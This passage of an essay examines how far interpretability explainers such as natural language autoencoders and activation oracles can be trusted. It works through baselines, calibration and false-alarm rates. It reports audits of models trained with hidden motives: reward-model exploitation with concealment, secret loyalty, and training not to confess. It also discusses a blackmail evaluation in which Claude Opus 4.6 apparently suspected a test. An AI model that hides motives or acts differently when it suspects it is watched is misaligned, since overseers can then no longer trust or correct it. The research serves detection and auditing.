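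Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test. On the largest model, Pythia-6.9b, the results for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that even the same word never looked the same twice. The scores for this control stayed near chance. (They used the scoring method of Paulo and colleagues, and Chen found a shortcut in the current version of that software. If the shortcut was already there, a scoring model that relied on it should have beaten chance on the control as well.)

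The labels for the random copies may still be correct. A random network preserves some information about which word it received, so one of its features might respond only to "however" and be correctly labeled "the word 'however'". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across tokens. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained network's later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things.

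A high average score can come largely from labels that are true but trivial. Someone who cites that average as a reason to believe a label like "deception" needs to know how well the explainer does on features that no single word can account for. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work found that scores distinguished the two well in single-layer networks.

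### A comparison with human ratings

Language models do most of this scoring, but people have done it too. In most earlier studies, people rated how well a label fitted the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly. These ratings don't test whether the neuron also responds to other inputs that fit the label. If a neuron responds to dalmatians, the label "animal" fits all of its top images, even though the neuron is inactive for nearly every other animal.

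*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead asked paid raters which images contained the thing named in the label, and correlated their answers with the neuron's full range of activations. It compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, using 90 images and two raters per image for each label.

| Method | How it finds a label | Average correlation |
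|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts from a fixed list to the whole range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts with an image-and-text model | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent runs experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Matches activations to the dataset's own categories | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the top images | 0.120 |

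The two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods rely too much on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and that the labels vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

There are reasons for caution about the winner, Linear Explanations. Members of the same team had developed it, and it relies on SigLIP, an image model that the study also used to choose which images to show raters. The averages in the table also include estimates that supplemented the raters' answers with SigLIP's output. Linear Explanations still came first when only the raters' answers counted, but on one of the image models its lead was small (0.178 against 0.158 for Describe-and-Dissect). The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which probably lowered every score. The study also covers only labels that describe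 what activates neurons in image models. A language-model agent might be better at finding out how a neuron affects the output, which the study did not test.

### Reproducing published circuits

An explainer that describes how components work together can't be tested simply by having it predict activations, so researchers compare its conclusions with those of human experts. Haklay and colleagues collected six published circuit analyses and tested whether their agent would reach the same conclusions. In one task, called *indirect object identification* (IOI), a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary.

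For each component, a judge (GPT-5) read the agent's description and picked the published description that matched it best. It chose among the groups of components that the human experts had distinguished. The last column of the table gives the calculated expected score of a judge who picks a group at random.

| Task | Target model | Components | Groups | Blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 17% |
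| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 14% |
| Comparing numbers | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 50% |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 33% |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Tracking what is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 25% |

Haklay and colleagues also tested a *one-shot* baseline, in which the same language model received the results of a fixed set of experiments and described the component straight away. Both systems came fairly close to the human experts but did not consistently match them. The agent chose its own experiments and averaged 4.5 rounds per component, yet it did no better overall than the baseline. Some of its experiments were sensible, such as replacing the people in the IOI sentence with companies to see whether a component responded to grammar or to meaning, but scoring only the final description does not measure the quality of the experiments.

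The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. The head that fitted its "previous token" label in only 42% of cases is one example, and Haklay and colleagues found similar problems with several heads in the box-tracking circuit. An agent could lose points for correctly reporting such a head's mixed behaviour.

A more serious problem is that the answers are public. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the IOI circuit from memory, down to the layer and number of each component, and GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing it. Claude's knowledge of the circuit was hard to detect from its reports, which did not mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still contained errors. Claude did not say that it knew the paper on the box-tracking task, but it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

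The noise test from the opening section was an attempt to separate memory from evidence. Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

The agent receives the real result at α = 0 and only the shuffled one at α = 1. Both systems were run on the IOI circuit three times at each setting, with α at 0 and from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The drop in performance above 0.7 shows that the systems were not just reciting memorized answers, since noise would not affect those.

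The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret. At α = 0.6, a result with one large value would usually show a false peak higher than the true one (0.6 against 0.4 of the original height). But shuffling scatters the false peaks, while the true peak recurs from prompt to prompt, so a careful reader of many results might still find it. An explainer that remembered the published circuit would produce the same flat stretch. Testing the explainer on an unpublished circuit would be a much better way to tell whether it was reading the results or remembering the answer than adding more noise to this one.

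Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights of every pair of heads, measured the change in the model's predictions, and checked whether the agent had grouped interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groups scored −0.28 on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the agent's groups scored 0.03 on average, and the experts' groups scored 0.21.

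In this test, the answer comes from the target model, which is an advantage. But it tests only how the agent groups heads, so an agent could sort them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. It doesn't remove the problem of memory either, because an agent that remembered the experts' groups would also get 0.21.

### Networks with built-in answers

Researchers can avoid relying on published analyses by building test cases whose answers they already know. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, gives the explainer a function it can query but not look inside, such as a numerical rule with an exception for part of its range, and checks the explainer's description against the function's definition. Tracr compiles a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Researchers then know exactly what every part does, but the weights look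 quite different from those that training produces. InterpBench narrows this difference by training transformers to implement a circuit chosen in advance.

These cases are good for exposing an explainer that makes things up, since the correct answer is known. But the functions and circuits are small and tidy, and none of them contains anything like the suspicion in the blackmail report.

### An audit of a model with a planted motive

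Tests with planted behaviours come closer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It tries to get high scores from the *reward model*, which grades a language model's answers during training, by exploiting the reward model's supposed flaws. Researchers first trained this version of Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study that lists 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

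An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of tools, including the NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the paper that describes the planted motive. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model knows about the flaws as a documented phenomenon; finding odd behaviour such as the chocolate wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

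Agents with the NLA could find the motive without any access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and found text that connected the chocolate to known flaws of reward models. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, while the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. But when agents could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, they did well with search alone, and the NLA was more of a distraction than a help. It also didn't help them find noticeably more of the odd behaviours.

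This is a success on a hard case, but the result depends heavily on the choice of layer. The NLA in the audit read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for flaws of reward models. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their general evaluations, often mentioned individual flaws but never the reward model behind them. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't have the earlier research to go by, and could easily pick a layer where the motive doesn't show up.

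It is also not certain where the NLA's information came from. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the invented documents, and its explanations sometimes named the Oxford study. That detail may have been encoded in the activations, or something in the activations may have led the NLA to recall it from the documents. The difference need not concern an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters a lot for the track record, because an explainer that relies on its own memory might do much worse on information that a model picks up from a single conversation. The agents also investigated only one model with one motive, however many times they ran.

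### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide much more variety, with 56 models. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

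The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second language model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

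Activation oracles were among the best of the tools that use the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general prompts through each model and asked the oracle five times about every token. The oracle beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But how well tools that use internals worked depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned it from conversations they made almost no difference, and with the stronger training against confessing they often lowered the success rate.

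A track record on one kind of planted model may not carry over to another kind, even when both models have the same behaviour. The motive in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit came largely from documents, which Sheshadri and colleagues found to be the easier case.

Sheshadri and colleagues also report that tools which turned up good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. It used the tool too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a guess. The success rate therefore measures the explainer and the investigator together. An oracle could describe a model's secret loyalty correctly and get no credit because the agent overlooked it. The success rate can also overstate how much the explainer helped, since an agent with ten guesses can list familiar bad behaviours. A test in which the agent submits ten guesses without contacting the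 model would show how often this succeeds. The comparison with chat alone partly corrects for it, because an agent with chat can make the same lucky guesses.

### Answering from recovered text

Explainers that read activations can also pass a test by working out what the model was reading. An activation contains a good deal of information about the preceding text, so an oracle can roughly reconstruct that text and answer the question as any reader of it would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this *text inversion* in *Building Better Activation Oracles* and treat it as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles.

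If a conversation contains obvious flattery, an oracle that recovers the conversation from the activations can correctly answer whether the model is flattering the user, but so could someone who read only the conversation. The blackmail report is open to the same worry, because many readers would find the scenario staged. An explainer that recovered the outline of the story might write that it feels like a constructed scenario based on its own inference from that outline, whether or not Opus 4.6 represented it that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle draw inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

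Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. An NLA can't copy every input in full, because its text is limited to about 500 tokens and its training included longer inputs, but a summary of the input would be enough to answer many questions. They also scored their NLAs on five tasks with known answers, and say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of them. They use the scores to compare NLAs with each other. The scores would be much less useful as a general record of how well NLAs read a model's thoughts.

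Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests meant to make text inversion less useful. In one test, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens in different contexts and passes if its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recognises those tokens will fail. But the activations also carry information about the earlier context, so an oracle that recovers the earlier text could still pass.

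In a different approach to making training questions, a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, though the activations might already determine the answer. Answering such questions is closer to what a researcher wants from an oracle, because the answer isn't yet in the text. The method still depends on the language model's judgement of what a reader could have guessed.

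The most direct check is to give another model the text and see whether the oracle does better. An oracle given only the last activation scored 1.26 out of 5 at explaining why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. With the last 50 activations it scored 2.10, better than the target model, Qwen3-8B, scored with the full text. But only the oracle had special training. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the same questions with the text in place of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and don't consider it strong evidence. If it held up, researchers could still use oracles to find which activation contains a piece of information, but oracles would be no better for monitoring a model than another model trained to read the text.

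A badly chosen measure can also make a record look worse than it is. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues tested tended to answer "No" to everything. On one test for flattery, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when there was flattery than when there was none, with an AUC of 0.83, so it could detect flattery even though its answers didn't show it.

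### What a sound record would report

A score means little without a baseline, the best score someone could get while ignoring the explanation. Chen proposes that researchers always report the two together, and treat a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the baseline and falls to the baseline or below when they shuffle the explanations. For explainers that read activations, the corresponding checks are to test a model that sees only the text and to give the explainer activations from the wrong prompts.

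Suppose an NLA is right about suspicion in 180 of 200 planted cases, half of them with suspicion and half without. With activations from the wrong prompts it is right in 101, about the chance level, so its answers clearly depend on the activations. A model trained on the text alone is right in 172, eight fewer than the NLA. These totals don't show whether the NLA detects anything that a reader of the text would miss, so we also need its results on the 28 cases that the text-only model got wrong. If the NLA is right in 24 of those, it does detect something more. If it is right in only 8, it must have agreed with the text-only model on all 172 of the others, and it may be doing little more than reading the text.

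The cases should also be new to the explainer, the agent that uses it and the judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an auditor that doesn't know the relevant paper, which is a reasonable start. But even a good test set doesn't stay new. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and evaluation code so that others could build on them, and future language models may learn the 14 behaviours from that release. Laboratories that want to rely on a track record will probably have to keep making new cases and hold some back.

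## What an average says about one explanation

Suppose an NLA passes all these checks, and a laboratory can trust its record of 180 correct explanations out of 200. The NLA's latest explanation is that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The record alone does not establish that this explanation has a 90% chance of being true.

That follows only if the report is like a random draw from the population that supplied the 200 cases, and if the researchers know nothing about it that sets it apart from those cases. Testing more cases would shrink the sampling error, which is already modest (180 out of 200 is consistent with a true success rate of about 85% to 93%), but it wouldn't help with either condition. The blackmail report seems unlikely to meet either one, because it comes from a staged scenario and attracts attention for its content, whereas a fair test includes every answer the NLA gives, dull or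 not.

### What a clean record rules out

A laboratory might hope for an explainer that makes no errors at all in testing. If the explainer's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, it gets through n of them without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

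The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 clean cases the bound is 1.5%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. An explainer with a higher error rate could still produce the same clean record, but less than 5% of the time. The bound gives little assurance if the laboratory tried twenty explainers and published only the one without mistakes, since about one in twenty would have a clean record by chance even with an error rate right at the bound.

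The bound also assumes that the judge catches every error. If the judge misses half of them at random, a clean record only puts the error rate below about 6/n.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the samples are independent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested oracles on models that hide a secret word, with 6,000 samples per oracle. But there were only 20 words, and all 300 samples for a word came from the same fine-tuned model. If an oracle had been right every time, 3/n with n = 6,000 would put its error rate below 0.05%. If success depends mostly on the word, n is closer to 20 and the exact bound is about 14%. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on the 14 hidden behaviours in AuditBench would be consistent with an error rate as high as 19%. For the single planted motive in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5,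 the bound is 95%, however many times the agents run.

### Which cases are similar enough

Choosing a reference class raises the generality problem again in statistical form, because one claim belongs to many classes with different success rates. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, the oracle for Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 40% of samples overall, but in 83% when the word was "moon" and 12% when it was "rock". The oracle for Gemma-3-27B named "rock" in 59% of samples.

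An auditor can't look up the oracle's accuracy for the secret word, because she knows only the oracle's answer. How often the oracle is right when the secret is "moon" differs from how often it is right when it answers "moon". An oracle that always answered "moon" would score perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the second.

The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that still contains enough cases, but narrowing the class leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. Perhaps only 12 of the NLA's 200 cases concerned suspicion in staged scenarios, and it was right in 9 of them. That is 75%, but it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 91%. The rate across all 200 cases is more precise, but it may not apply to suspicion in staged scenarios.

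There is some direct evidence that accuracy can improve for one class of claims but not another. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, changed the training of NLAs for Qwen3-8B in several ways, one of which rewarded true claims about the text. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. They also tested claims about why the model gave an answer. Qwen3-8B saw 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark on the correct option in the first 30 and on a wrong option in the last. When it got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to decide from the NLA's output whether the mark had influenced the model.

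Scores on this test did not improve with the changes or with training beyond the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Whatever the reason, someone who saw only the improved accuracy on claims about the text would have expected too much from this NLA's account of the model's motives.

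### Rare states and false alarms

Even the right class can mislead if the reported state is rare. The following numbers are invented. An explainer reports suspicion in 90% of the transcripts in which the model suspects a test (its hit rate) and in 5% of those in which it doesn't (its false-alarm rate). The model suspects a test in 1% of transcripts. In 10,000 transcripts, the explainer would do this:

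| | Model suspects a test | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explainer reports suspicion** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Explainer does not** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The explainer is right in 9,495 cases, or about 95%. But only 90 of its 585 reports of suspicion are true, which is about 15%. In general, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and a share π of transcripts with real suspicion,

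share of alarms that are true = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

If a laboratory tests the same explainer on planted cases, half of them with suspicion, 95% of its alarms will be true, because suspicion is much more common in the test than in ordinary use. In ordinary use, where only 1% of cases involve suspicion, overall accuracy is a poor guide, since an explainer that never reported suspicion would be right 99% of the time. When this explainer reports no suspicion, it is right in 99.9% of those cases, so its negative reports deserve far more trust than its alarms.

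For 90% of the alarms to be true at this prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. By the 3/n bound, showing a rate that low takes around 3,000 transcripts without suspicion and no false alarms. Real tests are much smaller. The measure of suspicion that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, which fits a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The measure uses explanations from 50 random tokens per transcript and flags the transcript if any of them indicates suspicion. Even if each explanation had only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts without suspicion would be flagged.

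The blackmail report is more credible than the invented alarms, because suspicion is probably not rare in that scenario. Of the 16 evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the blackmail scenario was the only one in which Opus 4.6 openly voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. If the model suspected a test in 30% of the blackmail transcripts, 89% of the invented explainer's alarms there would be true. (Suspicion may be less common in transcripts where the model doesn't voice it.) A reader could therefore be right to believe the explainer's report in a blackmail test but doubt an identically worded one from a coding session.

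The measure can also miss a lot. On the blackmail evaluation, suspicion showed up less often by this measure than in the model's own words, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. The lack of a mention in this NLA's explanations is therefore weaker evidence of absence than the lack of a mention in the invented explainer's.

### Sorting claims by kind

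A laboratory can make a track record more informative by scoring each type of claim separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that the text could confirm or refute. About 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as alleged quotations. Haiku sometimes put a claim in the wrong category, but the gap between themes and the rest is large.

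Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token had appeared at earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. In practice, the researchers read NLA output for its themes and give more weight to specific claims that recur.

Separate scoring also shows how much a success rate depends on what one counts. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only an NLA's explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But a judge that split the explanations into single claims and compared them with the text found 76% to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted.

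One of their examples shows how both can be true. The text gives the real name behind a singer's stage name. The NLA's explanation is indeed about somebody's real name, but it supplies three different ones, all invented. A reader could easily match it to the right text and would be badly wrong to believe any of the names. (Not every unsupported claim is false. A correct statement about what the model expects to come next might also find no support in the text so far.)

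The 2026 experiments in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* matched explanations to their activations among 40 candidates 95% of the time, even after one claim had been made false. So a score for whole explanations may barely change when the one claim that matters is false.

Claim-level scores have a weakness too, because vague claims are easier to get right. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, the NLA's text became vague and full of hedges, so they now reward them only briefly at the end. A claim can also be true by luck. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, therefore checks both whether each claim is true of the source and whether it is grounded, meaning that reversing the claim makes the reconstructed activation worse.

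None of these rates applies well to the sentence about a "constructed scenario". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their figures cover only claims about the input. A judge who scored the sentence against the transcript would probably mark it correct, because the scenario is artificial. The NLA's record would then improve even though nobody had tested what the model believed.

### How sure the oracle is

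A confidence score for each answer would be more informative still. Such scores have good *calibration* if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The secret-word task is suited to testing calibration because every sample has an exact answer, so nobody has to judge whether a response is correct.

Torrielli and colleagues tested oracles for four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. The target model, trained to hide one of the 20 words, received a prompt such as "Hint me". The oracle then received the target's activations from the last ten tokens, along with a question about the secret word. Depending on the oracle and the method, 17% to 65% of the answers were right, whereas an oracle without the activations could have got at most 5% right.

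They compared five sources of confidence:

- the probability the oracle gave to the word it wrote;
- the share of twenty sampled answers that agreed on the most common word;
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was;
- the probability it gave to the label "very high" when it had to choose among five confidence labels;
- *forced choice*, in which the oracle writes nothing and the software compares the probabilities of all 20 candidate words.

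The table shows the range across the four oracles, with the twenty answers sampled at a temperature of 1, the standard setting for how random the samples are. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten confidence bands. AUC here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

| Source of confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | AUC |
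|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement over twenty samples | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

Calibration error and AUC are both necessary. If an oracle is right 22% of the time, using its track record alone as a confidence score means attaching "22%" to every answer. The calibration error would be zero, but the AUC would be 0.5, because the score doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

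The confidence score that an oracle writes is not a useful guide to whether its answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one pair of samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the Qwen oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. Agreement over twenty samples gave the correct answer 75% and the incorrect one 10%. The five confidence labels are somewhat informative, but only if we use the probabilities the oracle assigns to them, since the most likely label was nearly always "very high".

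Agreement between samples works best when the answer has to be free text and the auditor can tune the temperature. Five secret words with known answers are enough to tune it. On the same task, Bauer and colleagues used agreement to filter their oracle's answers. The oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time on the 19.4% of items where at least eight of ten samples agreed.

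Forced choice does better than any other method because the oracle often has information that its free-text answers leave out. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. The oracle produced "secret", "password" or nothing, and forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. But forced choice needs a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden motive doesn't have. Donnelly and colleagues' oracle did only a little better than chance at detecting suspicion of a test, even though that question has only two possible answers.

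Calibration can also fail to carry over to new cases. Torrielli and colleagues corrected the scores with a curve fitted to samples with known answers. On Qwen3-8B, when they fitted a logistic curve to a random half of the samples, the agreement score's calibration error on the other half was 0.024. When they fitted it to ten of the words and tested it on the other ten, the error was 0.094. (Qwen3.6-27B showed no such loss.) Even the worthless written number reached an error of 0.009 on the random split, because the curve had only captured the oracle's average accuracy.

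### Whether confidence is a record or evidence

The two answers about "blue" came from the same oracle, with the same track record, yet one got 75% and the other 10%. The difference must come from the individual cases, which is a good reason to count agreement as case-by-case evidence. Wrong answers also tend to get less agreement, at least with secret words, so agreement meets the case-by-case ground's definition of evidence. Agreement still counts as case-by-case evidence even if people trust it only because it has worked before, since they trust many experiments for the same reason.

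An auditor who gets 15 matching answers out of 20 can't assume that the shared answer has a 75% chance of being right until someone has checked how often such answers are right. The rate of agreement depends on the temperature, which the auditor chooses. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, the calibration error of agreement fell from 0.613 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.040 at 1.75. Agreement therefore lets the auditor replace the success rate for all of the oracle's answers with the rate for a narrower class, the answers on which the oracle's outputs mostly match at that temperature. That rate is still a track record.

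Which of these readings is right depends on the kind of error the explainer makes. Suppose researchers sample each explanation many times for the 585 alarms in the invented example and keep only the alarms that recur. If 80% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones recur, 72 true and about 50 false alarms remain, and the share of true ones rises from 15% to 59%. But if the false alarms arise because the NLA infers suspicion from any story that looks staged, it would make the same inference almost every time. If 80% of the false alarms therefore recur as well, 72 true and 396 false ones remain, and the share is still 15%.

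Success with secret words doesn't show which of these applies to reports of suspicion. Repetition across neighbouring tokens has the same limitation, because one verbalizer reads them all and could misread them all in the same way. Confidence scores are therefore mainly track-record evidence. They can make a record much more useful and help an auditor choose which reports to look at first, but they are only as good as the known-answer cases behind them. By contrast, an error in the NLA could not have produced the mistranslated training data that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found behind the Russian replies.

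## Checking each explanation by prediction, intervention and outside evidence

Tracing a behaviour to faulty training data takes far more work than reading a confidence score. The best argument for doing that work in each case is that an explainer's errors may be rare, correlated and harmful.

Suppose two explainers each write 10,000 explanations and get 100 of them wrong. The first explainer's errors are scattered over minor details, and each costs $10 to fix. The second explainer's errors are all about hidden motives, which it misses every time for the same reason, and a company releases a dangerous model as a result. Both explainers are 99% accurate, because accuracy counts every error equally. Reading more of the second explainer's output wouldn't have revealed the fault, because its errors are consistent with one another, but one good check on any of those 100 explanations could have.

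A separate score for claims about motives would also expose the second explainer, if there were test cases in which the hidden motives were already known. The argument is therefore strongest where such cases are missing or unconvincing, as they are for unspoken suspicion. It also depends on the check being able to catch the explainer's mistakes, which varies from check to check.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

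A true explanation should help people predict what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's neuron labels this way. They sampled 300 labels that were among the best, with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, a language model listed words and phrases that fitted it, and the researchers placed these in sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

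On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. The neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five excerpts with strong activations and five random ones, so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A tester who reads the label and tries "2001" finds the mistake at once.

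Explanations of a model's behaviour allow a similar test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one conversation, the open model Gemma-3-27B described the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

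This result is good evidence that the names caused the mistake in this prompt, but it doesn't show what happened inside Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat the agent's written explanations as correct answers, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

They also tested whether explainers help an agent predict these effects without making the edits. The agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions it could also call one interpretability tool up to five times. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 predictions about Gemma.

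| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. Opus changed its answers in response to the tools, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one of the gains, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The NLA's output contained no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, and Opus correctly concluded that a reminder about what chatbots do wouldn't change the recommendation.

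In one of the losses, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's text referred to examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc". Without the NLA, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

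The NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. A judge found an explicit statement of the link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed behaviour. So even if an NLA can detect that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, these results give little reason to rely on it to show that this suspicion is why the model refrained from blackmail.

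The test covers only behaviour whose cause can be found by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as evidence against the tools in harder cases, such as unspoken suspicion, but not as decisive evidence. They also explain why the same kinds of tools did better on models with planted behaviours. A planted secret is often easy to notice because it appears in the tool's output but not in the prompt. The suspicion in the blackmail report may be more like a planted secret if nothing in the scenario mentions a test.

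### Editing what the model represents

A neuron can respond to years even if the model doesn't use it to process them. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a second test. While the model completes "The year after 2023 is", they replace the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match the other prompt's year. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested. The labels could still be right about what activates the neurons, because a model may spread a concept over so many neurons that changing one has no visible effect.

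With an NLA, researchers can make the change by editing the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit many times. This suggests the model plans its rhyme in advance.

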